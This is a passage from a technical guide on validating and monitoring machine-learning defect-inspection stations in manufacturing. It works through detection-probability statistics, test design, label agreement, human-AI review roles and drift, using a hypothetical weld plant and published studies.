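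The same rarity lowers the POD that the plant needs, because the harm formula multiplies the defect rate by the miss rate. With one defective part in 100,000 and a POD of 90%, about one part in a million is an escape, compared with one in 10,000 at the weld plant, where the POD is 98%. Proving 90% with 29 defects may be enough for the first plant, provided its defect rate is that low. Evidence for that rate should come from outside the station under test, which can't count the defects it misses.

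Gandossi and Simola propose another way to deal with the shortage of test defects. They treat other evidence, such as physical modelling and past experience, as equivalent to a number of successful trials. If an expert panel valued that evidence at 30 trials, the test would need 29 real defects instead of 59. This is reasonable for ultrasound because engineers understand its physics well. It is harder to justify for a trained network because no comparable theory predicts which images it will get wrong.

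### What studies of trained models have found

The bridge study is one of the few to evaluate a trained model and human inspectors using the same kind of probability-of-detection curve. Kompanets and colleagues compared their network with two published curves for visual inspection, one from the classification society DNV GL and one from an American study by Campbell and colleagues. The network's a₉₀ was 117 mm, compared with about 139 mm on the Campbell curve and 372 mm on the DNV GL curve. In a simulated population of cracks that varied widely in length and averaged 37 mm, the network missed 20% of the total crack length, against 34% and 43% for human inspectors.

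For cracks longer than about 150 mm, the Campbell curve gives a higher probability of detection than the network's. At 300 mm, the probabilities are 99.5% and 95%. Campbell's inspectors were not tested on cracks that long, so this part of their curve is an extrapolation, but Kompanets and colleagues consider it plausible that people rarely miss very long cracks, while the network may mistake one for background.

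The comparison probably favors the network. The photographs came from routine inspections, and the researchers knew the crack lengths from marks that inspectors had drawn on the steel. The test therefore included only cracks that people had already found, and the marks may have helped the network find them. The two human curves also come from cracks and conditions different from those in the network's test.

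The evidence for the effect of image resolution is stronger, because it comes from comparing the network with itself. Adding pixels per millimetre to the model as a variable improved the fit far more than chance would explain. The resulting formula puts a₉₀ at about 370 mm with 1.5 pixels per millimetre and about 20 mm with 17. A POD curve therefore applies only to one camera at one distance, and if the weld plant moves its camera back, it needs a new curve.

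Elen and colleagues tested a commercial ultrasonic inspection system from the Finnish firm Trueflaw on mock-ups of pipe welds that join two different metals. Most of the flaws were cracks grown by repeated heating and cooling. The system found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 in all. The reported 95% bounds on the detection rate run from 81% to 99%, so the test isn't enough to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. The probability of a false call was 44%, which lowered accuracy to 0.42 and F1 to 0.60.

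Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* also reports that a later version, from the same year (2025), found every flaw but made more false calls. If it was tested on the same 40 flaws, finding them all shows a POD of at least 93%. Its higher false-call rate suggests that some of the gain came from a more sensitive setting, much like lowering the threshold at the weld plant.

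Sensitive settings are practical where a person checks everything the model marks. The Electric Power Research Institute's *EPRI Journal* (2025) reports that analysts had to look at about 3% of the data in field trials of a nuclear inspection model tuned towards detection. A model of this kind first evaluated data in a qualified inspection in June 2025, at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden (ASNT, *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*).

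Earlier studies reported strong results from small sets of flaws. *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data* (2023), by Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues, reports 99% accuracy and an F1 of 0.984 on 343 ultrasonic scans of Airbus A380 parts, 99 of them with defects. All the missed defects were folds, a type with few and small examples, and this pattern is not visible in the accuracy or F1. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) compared a deep network with human inspectors, after using software to multiply a small set of flaws by inserting copies into clean scans.

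### When a larger defect is harder to find

The logistic curve always rises with flaw size when b₁ is positive. This assumption is sensible for most physical methods, since a larger flaw reflects more sound or covers more pixels, but ASTM notes that an inspection able to detect one size with a given probability may still miss a larger flaw. Tilt is a common reason. In the X-ray simulations of Xia and colleagues, turning a tight crack by a few degrees could make an obvious signal invisible, whatever the crack's depth.

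A trained model adds another reason, because it may have been trained to detect large flaws using only small ones. Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection*, tested this on a pipe weld with six flaws between 2 and 26 mm high. They copied the flaws' echoes into thousands of images, often at reduced strength to imitate smaller flaws, and trained networks on different selections of the images.

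One network, trained without the 17 mm crack, was tested on a version of it scaled down to 13.6 mm and detected only the crack's two edges. The network examined the weld through a window 96 mm wide, and when the crack filled the window, the image no longer resembled the smaller flaws in the training set. The same network found every small flaw in that scan, including flaws of 1.6 and 2.4 mm that a couple of human inspectors had missed. All the inspectors found the large flaws. In practice the marks at the edges would have alerted an analyst, but no analyst would see them at a station that judges each image separately and then ships the part.

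Shape mattered as well as size. A network trained only on a 6 mm crack kept missing a 6 mm machined notch, whose echo has one peak where the crack's has two. A network trained on flaws of 2 to 6 mm missed six of more than 500 copies of the slightly tilted 17 mm crack but found the larger, straight crack every time. Networks trained on simulated notches did worst, missing some of the largest flaws and raising dozens of false calls.

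Most of the study's a₉₀/₉₅ values look better than this. A network trained on the smallest flaws reached 1.05 mm, and one trained only on the two largest reached 7.65 mm. The network trained only on the 6 mm crack had the worst value. But every test image came from the same six physical flaws, so the large number of images gives little evidence of how the networks would perform on a seventh flaw. Three of the networks also made so few errors that the researchers had to add invented misses below 0.2 mm to get a sensible curve from the software.

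A rising curve can hide this kind of failure, because missing a few large defects flattens the whole fit instead of producing a dip at those sizes. AFGROW's damage-tolerance handbook recommends as many cracked sites as the budget allows, partly to cover a broader range of crack types. ASTM tells analysts to investigate any miss among the large sizes and, unless something had obstructed the flaw, to report the results with and without it. For a trained model, such a miss deserves more attention than the fitted a₉₀/₉₅, because it may be the only sign of a type of defect that the model can't recognise.

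The weld plant should therefore test large and oddly shaped defects separately. A gap that runs the full length of the seam has no ends for the model to detect, and it may look like the shadow beside a good weld. Two or three such welds in a set of 299 would hardly affect the overall result. To show a POD of 90% for full-length gaps, the plant needs 29 of them.

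## Validation before release, with defect samples, labels and human inspectors

A station that catches all 299 test defects has shown a catch rate of at least 99% only if those defects resemble the ones the line will make, none of the parts were used to develop the model, and every part is actually defective. Validation means showing this before release for the whole station, including its lights, its conveyor and any people who review its rejects. Most mistakes in a test make the measured catch rate higher than the true one.

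### Where the test defects come from

Natural defects, which the line makes by accident, are the most realistic, but a plant has only the ones that somebody caught. If the weld plant's current inspectors mostly catch wide gaps, a test set taken from their reject bin will be mostly wide gaps. Finding the defects they miss is expensive. If the inspectors catch 80 of the 100 bad welds a day, the other 20 are scattered among about 19,900 accepted welds, so the plant would have to X-ray about 1,000 accepted welds to find one of them and 29,000 to find 29.

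Engineers can also make defects on purpose, for example by lowering the laser power or holding the two pieces slightly apart. They can then produce as many defects as they need, in any size, but a made defect may not look like a natural one, as with the machined notch in the earlier ultrasonic study. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an ECA Foundation guide for makers of injectable drugs, accepts substitute defects in a test kit if they match real ones in size, shape, colour and the way particles move.

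The weld plant can check its made defects by running them alongside natural ones of the same size. Counting hits and misses is a weak check. If the station catches 27 of 30 natural defects and all 30 made ones, the made ones look easier to detect, but even if both groups were equally easy, all three misses would be natural defects about one time in eight. Comparing the model's scores for the two groups uses more information from each part and will reveal a difference sooner.

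Synthetic defects exist only as images, made by a generator or by pasting a real flaw into a picture of a good part. They are useful for training but are poor evidence in testing, because the generator may draw only the kinds of flaw that the model already handles. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (Recommended Practice 13, 2021) allows simulated data in training if the developer declares and justifies it. It then calls for a blind trial, in which the developers know nothing about the test data beforehand.

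Inspectors of nuclear plants have long tested their methods on flaws that are physically difficult to detect, such as badly oriented cracks. For a trained model, ENIQ adds tests on flaw types that were scarce in the training data, even if a person would find them easy to detect. It also suggests including some flaws below the required size to show how much margin the system has.

The test must also cover production conditions. If the weld plant makes three variants on two welding machines over three shifts, there are 18 combinations, and 299 defects spread evenly give 16 or 17 in each. Catching all 16 defects in a combination shows only that the catch rate there is at least 83%, so the plant can't prove 99% for each combination. It can still look for clusters of misses. If the station misses three defects and all three come from the same combination, chance is an unlikely explanation, because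 it would produce this in only about one in 324 such tests.

### Keeping each part on one side of the split

Developers divide their images into a training set, a tuning set and a test set. ENIQ calls the tuning set "test" data and the final set "qualification" data, so a plant should ask its vendor which one a reported figure comes from. If developers divide the images at random, images of the same part end up in both the training and test sets. With 36 images per part, as on the Bosch line, and a fifth of the images set aside at random, fewer than one part in 3,000 would have all its images in the training set. The model can then score well on the test by recognising parts it has already seen.

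Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, measured how much the split between training and test data matters. They took apart a defective BMW gearbox and a defective Mini gearbox and chose 46 components. They rotated each component in front of a camera, photographed each tooth from both sides, and cut the photographs into 15,588 small images, which they labelled good or defective by the visible wear. They trained and tested the same networks on four different splits.

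| How the images were split | What is new to the model in the test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing but the individual image | Above 96% |
| By camera set-up | The other side of the teeth | Lower |
| By component design | Components of a different design | Lower |
| By component category | A whole type of component, such as splines | 63% to 71% |

(The figures are for networks trained in full. One that kept a ready-made, frozen image encoder fell from 91% to 63%.)

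The score in the last row is close to worthless, because a program that rejected every image in the dataset would score about 64% if F1 is calculated for the defective class. The score probably dropped because most of the components had either mainly good teeth or mainly damaged ones. A network can then learn that a certain gear is bad without learning what damage looks like, and this raises its score under the random split because the same gear also appears in the test set.

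Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent it by adding a training term that encourages the network to represent all defective images similarly, whatever the component. This raised the average on the hardest split from about 71% to 76%. Nearly all of the gain came from synchronizer bodies. Results for splines remained poor, and two other categories fell by about one point.

The right split depends on what the plant wants to claim. The category split is too hard a test for a station that only inspects one design. The weld plant needs to test on new specimens of a known design. None of the four splits does exactly this, because the split by design keeps identical components together. The result of such a test would probably lie between the first and third rows. Parts made within the same hour also share a tool condition and a batch of steel, so the plant should hold out whole production days, preferably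 the most recent ones.

### Labels and agreement between experts

A test compares the station's results with labels that people assigned, and people disagree. Suppose two experienced inspectors, A and B, each sort the same 1,000 weld images.

| | B says defective | B says good |
|---|---|---|
| A says defective | 10 | 10 |
| A says good | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 images, or 98%. But each of them called 2% of the images defective, and two people who did so at random would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of them. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that removes this chance agreement:

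κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low because A and B agree on only 10 of the 30 images that either of them called defective. A station that copied A's labels perfectly would catch just half of B's defects, so a claimed catch rate of 98% would mean little on these images.

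The first remedy is to write a standard with limits in millimetres and have the inspectors label the images again. A vote among three experts also helps. If each is wrong on 10% of images and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. But when an image is unclear, their errors are related, and only a physical test will settle whether there is a defect, which for the weld plant means cutting the doubtful welds open.

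Bauer and colleagues cleaned their labels by training networks on part of the data and checking by hand the images where the predictions differed from the labels. Over several rounds, the number of such images fell from 1,161 to 390. This method is efficient, but it never revisits an image that both the network and the first labeller got wrong, so it tends to move the labels towards the model's predictions. A second check was fairer because it covered all 635 images on which the model's prediction was uncertain, whether or not it matched the label. The researchers changed 106 of these labels, one in six. They warn that their criteria were subjective and that other people might judge the images differently.

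### Running the same part many times

In a repeatability trial, the plant sends the same parts through the station repeatedly. A frozen model gives the same score to the same image, so any variation comes from the rest of the station, such as the way a gripper sets the part down, vibration, or bubbles in a vial. The operator should remove and reload the part each time, because leaving it in place tests little more than camera noise.

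Repeated runs separate two stations that look identical in a single pass. Suppose both miss 2% of 100 test defects.

| | Station 1 | Station 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Always misses the same 2 defects | Misses any defect 2% of the time |
| Misses in 10 runs | 20, all on 2 parts | About 20, spread over some 18 parts |
| Escapes after a second pass | 2 in 100 | 0.04 in 100 |

Station 2 needs a better fixture or a lower threshold, and inspecting every part twice there would almost solve the problem. Station 1 has a blind spot, so a second pass would not help. The plant should also run good parts through repeatedly, because a good part that is rejected three times in ten is close to the threshold, and the system will reject many others like it.

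### The Knapp comparison

Makers of injectable drugs base their validation on repeated runs. Every filled container must pass a visual inspection, and USP's *Visual Inspection of Injections*, guidance from the US body that sets standards for medicines, describes that inspection as probabilistic. The same vial with the same particle may pass one day and fail the next. Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner developed a method based on this variability in 1980, according to Gassenbauer's *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Visual Inspection of Parenterals* (2025). European rules require automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection, and manufacturers usually show this with the Knapp comparison.

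A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug maker LEO Pharma applied it to a new machine in Vernouillet, France:

1. The team assembled a kit in which 10% of the units contained a particle and 90% were good. The particles included glass, steel, plastics, fibres and pieces of piston seal, each in several sizes.
2. Five qualified inspectors each went through the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts per unit. The share of rejections is that unit's probability of detection.
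3. Units that people rejected at least 70% of the time formed the reject zone. Those between 30% and 70% formed the grey zone, and the rest the accept zone.
4. The team averaged the detection rates of the units in the reject zone. This average, the reject zone efficiency, is the human benchmark.
5. The machine inspected each unit 50 times.
6. The team calculated the machine's average over the same units that people had put in the reject zone. The machine passes if its average is at least as high as theirs.

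An invented kit with five defective vials shows how the calculation works.

| Particle | People | Machine | Zone set by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 94% | 100% | Reject |
| Steel | 90% | 100% | Reject |
| Fibre | 74% | 60% | Reject |
| Plastic | 56% | 96% | Grey |
| Small piece of seal | 10% | 40% | Accept |

The human average over the reject zone is (94 + 90 + 74) / 3 = 86%, and the machine's is (100 + 100 + 60) / 3 = 86.7%. The machine passes, although it misses the fibre much more often than people do. Its better results on the last two vials also do not count. Posset and colleagues recommend comparing people and machine within each defect category, which would show the problem with fibres.

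The LEO Pharma team also checked whether the machine rejected defective vials because of their defects, which is especially valuable to check for a trained model. The product normally contains bubbles, so the machine could reject a defective vial because of a bubble and miss the particle. The team therefore looked at the saved images of rejected units, about 4,000 image sequences, and the effort led them to ask whether 50 runs were necessary.

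Tables by Knapp and his colleague Lee Abramson give a constant, which the team divides by the number of units in the reject zone to get the number of runs. For a benchmark of 88% the constant is 914, so 80 units require 914 / 80 = 11.4, rounded up to 12 runs, and 30 units require 31. Both designs involve roughly 950 inspections and are equivalent under the formula, but the kit with 80 defective units is the better test of a trained model, whose misses tend to depend on the kind of defect. The X-ray study in the previous section found far more variation between cracks than between readings of one crack.

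Human inspectors set the benchmark, so if they find certain fibres three times in four, a machine that does the same is good enough. Posset and colleagues also allow a kit without good units when the machine is tested against a fixed target instead of a human benchmark, since machines don't get tired or biased. That is reasonable for the catch rate, but such a kit can't measure false rejects. The guide tells firms to add each new kind of defect to the kit. Engineers will also want these specimens for training the model, so they should collect at least two specimens of each kind and keep one away from the developers.

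### How often people miss defects

Human performance is an imperfect benchmark. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones. Using inspectors' confidence ratings to guide repeat inspections was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

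Under the bell-curve model used earlier, See's two rates imply that the mean scores of good and defective parts are 1.42 standard deviations apart, compared with 4.38 for the weld station. To catch 98% of defects, the inspectors in See's study would have to reject about 74% of good parts. The weapons parts may have been harder to judge than the welds, so the gap may come from the tasks as much as from the difference between people and machines.

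The 85% catch rate is close to the industry average of 80% quoted by See, but rejecting 35% of good parts is unusual in visual inspection. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the typical error rate in industrial inspection at 20% to 30%, with misses much more common than false alarms. Very simple accept-or-reject tasks can reach one error in a thousand. Studies of penetrant testing, the dye method that can reveal whether a scratch is a crack, found detection rates of around 50%, so the weld plant should measure how well such a test performs before using it to clear doubtful marks. Gassenbauer reports that an inspector following the standard manual method has about a 4% chance of seeing a 50 µm particle in a clear 10 ml vial.

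Inspectors may also do better in an examination than at work. Posset and colleagues doubt that a qualification test can reproduce end-of-shift fatigue, because people whose jobs depend on the result are nervous and alert. Qualified inspectors can also fail a later test. GMP News' *FDA criticizes Manual Visual Inspection* describes an FDA visit to an Indian drug maker where the official picked a qualified inspector at random, who then failed a test with the firm's own kit. One person is little evidence about inspectors in general, but the case shows that a past qualification doesn't guarantee present skill.

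Working conditions also affect whether inspectors find flaws. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that flaws missed in reactor inspections over two decades were detectable with the equipment and procedures in use. It now often gives more weight to time pressure, poor communication and mistakes in reading the data than to the technology.

### Running the model alongside the existing inspection

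A test kit contains only a few hundred chosen parts, so the plant should also have the model score every part on the real line before it makes any decisions. During this trial, the existing inspection still decides what ships. The inspectors must not see the model's scores, which could sway their judgment and inflate their agreement with the model.

Suppose the weld plant does this for 20 working days, the current inspectors catch 80% of bad welds, the model catches 98%, and their misses are unrelated.

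| | Bad welds a day | In 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 78.4 | 1,568 |
| Only the model catches it | 19.6 | 392 |
| Only the inspectors catch it | 1.6 | 32 |
| Both miss it | 0.4 | 8 |

The 32 defective welds that only the inspectors catch are the most useful result, since they show what kinds of defect the model misses on real production. The plant should X-ray or cut open every weld on which the model and the inspectors disagree, because some of the model's apparent false rejects will be real defects. It also needs to examine a sample of the welds that both accepted to find defects that both missed. If the model and the inspectors tend to miss the same defects, there will be more than eight of these.

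Posset and colleagues suggest a shorter check, in which people re-inspect all or part of a batch that the machine has already inspected, for example 5,000 units. This check is weak when defects are rare. If one vial in 1,000 contains a particle, 5,000 vials contain about five. If the machine misses half of them, people who catch 80% of defects would find two of the missed vials on average. About 14% of the time they would find none, and the bad machine would look perfect. The re-inspection is useful for showing that nothing has gone badly wrong, but it can't replace a kit with many known defects.

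### Does a human check reduce the need for testing?

Plants often argue that a model needs less testing because a person stays in the process after release, but this holds only if that person sees every part, judges it independently of the model and stays attentive. ENIQ distinguishes four roles for a model, which differ in whether the person sees every part and whether they judge it independently.

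| Role of the model | Does a person see every part? | Is the person's judgement independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader: screens the data separately from the person | Yes | Yes, if the two are kept apart |
| Alerting aid: marks suspicious areas while the person examines everything | Yes | No |
| Pre-screener: the person examines only what the model marks | No | No |
| Sole judge | No | No person is involved |

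ENIQ concludes that the model requires qualification in every role. This includes use as a second reader, because an analyst who learns the model's results may start to rely on them, which turns the model into an alerting aid. When the model is a pre-screener, only the model checks the data it leaves unmarked, so testing must concentrate on its misses. ENIQ wrote the document for nuclear power plants but says its principles also apply to manufacturing.

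*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software auditing, summarises research that distinguishes two errors people make with automated aids. They commit errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the aid did not flag, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, studied how such errors arise in inspection. In their second experiment, 30 people looked for a small fracture in pictures of 81 chocolate bars, with five seconds per picture. A simulated AI first classified the chocolate as faulty or not. In half of the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

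When the box marked the real fracture, the error rate fell from 32.7% to 1.9%. When the AI correctly reported a fault but the box marked a sound bar, the error rate rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking showed that participants with a misplaced box spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the picture instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fracture in 54% of trials instead of 75%, which explains the extra errors. When the AI wrongly reported that the chocolate was fine, people missed the fracture 43% of the time without boxes and 51% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were not professional inspectors, and the AI was wrong in 30% of trials. In a factory, where the model is right far more often, people would probably check it less.

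Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found a different failure in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They gave 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. The false-reject rates below are calculated from the published averages.

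| | Defects caught | Good boards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 0.4% |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI on both measures. The AI was wrong on five boards, two of them missed defects, and these workers corrected most of its errors. But the published rates imply that they also passed at least four of the 26 defective boards that the AI had flagged correctly. They trusted the AI too little. The heatmap largely fixed this and reduced false rejects. Even so, workers with heatmaps caught no more defects than the AI did alone, because they dismissed about as many of its correct alarms as they found defects it had missed.

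The two experiments are compatible, because marks help people confirm real defects when they are in the right place and draw attention away from them when they are not. Senoner and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so their experiment doesn't show whether the score harmed the workers' performance or merely failed to help. They also excluded two workers for approving every board. That is reasonable when comparing heatmaps, but a plant that relies on human checks for safety needs to know how often this happens.

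The weld example shows what these results mean for escapes, assuming that the person has the final word in the two middle roles and that either the person or the model can reject a part in the second-reader role.

| Role of the model | Escapes a day | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | 0.4 | The person misses 20%, independently |
| Alerting aid | 3 to 20 | Error rates from the chocolate experiment with boxes, or 20% misses throughout |
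| Pre-screener | 4 to 22 | The person wrongly clears 1.9% or 20% of flagged defects |
| Sole judge | 2 | No person |

In both middle roles, the human check lets more bad welds through than the model would alone. Plants still use reviewers because they recover good parts that were wrongly rejected, and the weld station rejects 199 good parts a day. It is safer to let reviewers reject parts but not clear them, and to send the 297 flagged parts to a different kind of test.

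Posset and colleagues say that drug makers should not re-inspect containers already rejected, but they allow a "grey channel" for containers on which the machine is unsure. A vial with bubbles can rest there until the bubbles disappear, so the second inspection provides better information than the first. A drug plant that wants to recover good vials should therefore set the doubtful ones aside instead of rejecting them.

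The remaining condition is attention, which is hardest to maintain when the model is good. Inspectors reviewing every weld that the station accepts would look at 19,703 parts a day to find two bad ones. At ten seconds each, the standard time for a vial, this would take 55 hours. Posset and colleagues give a good-practice goal of 30 minutes of inspection followed by a break of at least five minutes, for no more than four hours in total. The plant would therefore need 14 inspectors, most of whom would not see a bad weld all day. See and colleagues warn that automation turns an active search into passive supervision, which worsens lapses in attention. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* describes the same difficulty in ultrasonic inspection, where most targets contain no flaw but inspectors must stay alert for one.

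Plants can make inspectors' verdicts more independent by having them record a verdict before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. If the weld plant does this, it might want the person and the model together to miss no more than 1% of defects. If the person catches 80% of what the model misses, a model with a 95% catch rate meets that target, since 5% × 20% = 1%. Showing a 95% catch rate takes 59 defects without a miss, compared with 299 for 99%.

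But the plant must also show that the person catches 80% of the defects that the model misses, which are likely to be the faint ones. To show this, the person must catch at least 14 such defects without missing any. A model that catches 95% of defects produces 14 misses only after about 280 test defects, so the saving in test defects almost disappears. An inspector whose true catch rate is 80% would also fail this test more than nine times in ten, so in practice the plant would need many more defects. A human check can make the whole process safer, but the plant still has to test the person and the model together, which takes about as much testing as a better model alone.

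### Multimodal models as reviewers

Some developers now want to give the reviewer's job to a multimodal model, which can read text such as product specifications as well as images. 科学网's *工程·新视界｜从“报警”到“判断”* (2026), a notice on a Chinese science news site, describes a review article on this idea by a team led from Hunan University. The team notes that a deviation from normal is not necessarily a defect, since it may be a permitted variation or a lighting effect. Its proposed system would examine anomalies flagged by a detector, take more images from other angles or under other light, look up tolerances, measure the part, and consult a person if the evidence was still insufficient. The notice gives no results from a factory.

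The same arithmetic applies to such a reviewer as to a human one. If it looks only at flagged parts, it cannot recover any defect that the first model accepted. If it clears 90% of the weld station's false rejects and 1% of the true defects, false rejects fall from 199 a day to 20, while escapes rise from two a day to three. To show that it clears no more than 1% of true defects, the plant must test it on 299 flagged defects, and the reviewer must keep all of them flagged. New images and measurements could make the reviewer worthwhile, because they add much more information than a second reading of the same picture.

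## Drift in light, equipment, products and standards

Drift is any change from the conditions in which engineers trained and tested a model, such as a change in the light, the camera, the parts or the rule for what counts as defective. If a station with a frozen model starts to miss more defects than it did in validation, something around the model has changed. Jourdan (2024), in *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, compares a training dataset to a snapshot of a process that later changes, and notes that the people running the plant may not notice the loss of performance.

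### Images, defect rates and definitions

Let x be the image of a part and y the truth about it, with y = 1 for a defective part and y = 0 for a good one. The probability of meeting a given image together with a given truth can be written in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y given x) × p(x) = p(x given y) × p(y)

Here p(x) describes which images turn up and how often, and p(y) is the defect rate. The term p(y given x) is the chance that a part with a given image is defective, which depends on how the plant defines "defective".

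| What changes | Typical causes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The images, p(x) | Ageing lamp, dirty lens, replaced camera, altered exposure setting or driver, vibration, shinier steel | Which parts are defective |
| The defect rate, p(y) | Worn tool, poor batch of material | What good and defective parts look like |
| The meaning of "defect", p(y given x) | Relaxed or tightened acceptance limit, new use for the part | The images |

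Some authors use "concept drift" only for a change in the meaning of "defect", but Jourdan uses it for all of these changes.

If the weld plant's bad welds double from 100 to 200 a day but look the same, the station still catches 98% of them, but 4 escape each day instead of 2, and expected injuries double. In practice, the look of the defects often changes too. In the earlier example, a worn welding head made shorter gaps, and escapes rose from 2 to 5.5 a day with no increase in bad welds.

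A change in the standard can do more damage in a day than an aging lamp does in a year. Suppose a customer starts using the welded part in a heavier seat, where a 0.5 mm gap that used to be harmless can cause a break. If the line makes 150 welds with this gap a day and the station accepts 90% of them, escapes rise by 135 a day. The images stay the same, so studying them would not reveal the change.

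### What a change in the images does to the scores

In the bell-curve model of the weld station, the scores of good and defective welds are 4.38 standard deviations apart. A change in the images can move both groups of scores or only one. The table shows the effect of a shift of half a standard deviation.

| Change in the scores | Escapes a day | False rejects a day | Parts in the reject bin |
|---|---|---|---|
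| None | 2 | 199 | 297 |
| All scores rise | 0.5 | about 675 | about 774 |
| All scores fall | 6 | about 47 | about 141 |
| Only the scores of defective welds fall | 6 | 199 | about 293 |

When all scores rise, the reject bin overflows and someone calls an engineer. If they all fall, escapes triple but rejects halve, so the production manager may conclude that the line has improved. A film of dust on the lens could lower only the defect scores, because it blurs a fine gap but hardly affects a plain seam. Escapes would again triple, but rejects would fall by only four, from 297, which is less than the normal day-to-day variation.

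### Between the lens and the model

Several processing steps between the lens and the model can also change the images. The camera sets an exposure time, amplifies the signal, converts it into colours, and may sharpen or compress the image. A driver update can suddenly alter any of these steps, as can a power cut that resets a setting to its default.

Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, argues that engineers should treat these steps as part of the model's working environment. Muthu, who leads a software team at the industrial computer maker Advantech, cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14% to 17% of images were classified differently on at least one type of mobile device. Phones process their images heavily and differ a lot from one another, so classifications would probably differ less often between two industrial cameras of the same type.

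Automatic exposure can hide defects even when nobody changes the settings. If a new lot of steel is darker, the camera lengthens the exposure. A bright reflection beside the seam may then saturate the sensor, hiding any gap inside the reflection.

Drift can affect hand-written rules too. Bosch's needle station ignores marks of 8 × 8 pixels or less. If a technician fitted a replacement lens with 10% less magnification, an 8-pixel mark would correspond to a flaw 11% longer than before, and the station would ignore larger flaws than the quality engineers approved.

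### A relaxed limit on infusion bags

Amneal's ropivacaine case shows how a supplier problem can turn into a change of standard. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Amneal Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2025), the firm rejected several batches of a sterile drug in late 2022 and early 2023 because the plastic bags shed white fibres. Its own investigators noted that the fibres were hard to see. For several batches, Amneal kept finding fibres in samples taken after every bag had passed visual inspection, which was direct evidence that defects were getting past inspection.

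Amneal then relaxed two limits, one on the rate of major defects and one on the overall rate of rejects. Both are percentages for a whole batch, so a bag with a fibre still counted as defective, but a batch could pass with more defective bags. If the limit had gone from 2% to 4%, for example, a batch with 3% defective bags would have failed before the change and passed after it. (The FDA redacted the real figures.) In the notation above, x is the inspection result for the batch, y is whether the batch is acceptable, and p(y given x) changed because Amneal relaxed the limits.

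Amneal recalled two lots in April 2025, after the FDA's inspection, and proposed new limits that the agency still considered too high. The recall was Class I, the most serious type, although nobody had reported an injury, according to HealthExec's *FDA issues Class I recall on dangerous infusion bags*.

The letter does not mention machine learning, but a trained model can pick up a relaxed standard through its labels. If people label new training images according to a looser limit for single parts, the next version of the model will accept what the previous one rejected, and it will still score well on a test set labelled the same way. Plants sometimes have good reason to relax a limit, for instance when load tests show that welds with a 0.5 mm gap hold. But Amneal relaxed its limit because its supplier couldn't meet the old one, which has no bearing on what a fibre does to a patient.

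### Noise, drift and new defects

Random noise averages out, and drift does not. The weld station's false rejects vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 14 a day, so a day with 225 instead of 199 means little. An average of 225 over ten days would be almost six standard deviations too high and would point to a real change. (This assumes that each weld varies independently. Welds made from the same coil of steel do not, so the normal variation is wider in practice.)

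An ageing lamp shifts the score of every part a little, which moves the median. A new type of defect affects only a few parts and adds a few extreme scores at most. If a cracked nozzle starts to spray metal droplets onto one weld in 5,000 on a line that makes 20,000 parts a day, four parts a day look unlike anything in the training images, and the other 19,996 score as before. A classifier has no class for droplets, so it may give none of the four an extreme score.

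A plant can find out whether the inspection station or the product has changed by keeping a good weld in a sealed box and running it through the station again. If the weld's score has changed, the cause is in the light, the camera or the fixture. If its score is the same but the day's production scores differently, the production welds have changed.

### A tool that wears

A worn tool is the most difficult case because the change it causes is harmless at first and dangerous later. Suppose a new welding nozzle makes seams that average 2.00 mm wide, with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm from part to part. Wear narrows the average by 0.01 mm a day, and a seam below 1.70 mm can break. An anomaly detector effectively measures the width and rejects any seam more than 3.09 standard deviations narrower than the average of its reference parts. With a new nozzle, it falsely rejects one seam in 1,000.

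The plant can leave the reference parts as they were on day 0, or it can replace them every five days with recent production.

| Day | Average width | Dangerous seams a day | Rejects a day, original reference | Escapes a day, reference replaced every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 mm | about 1 | about 2,800 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.85 mm | 27 | about 9,300 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.80 mm | 455 | about 16,400 | 89 |
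| 25 | 1.75 mm | about 3,170 | about 19,400 | about 2,800 |

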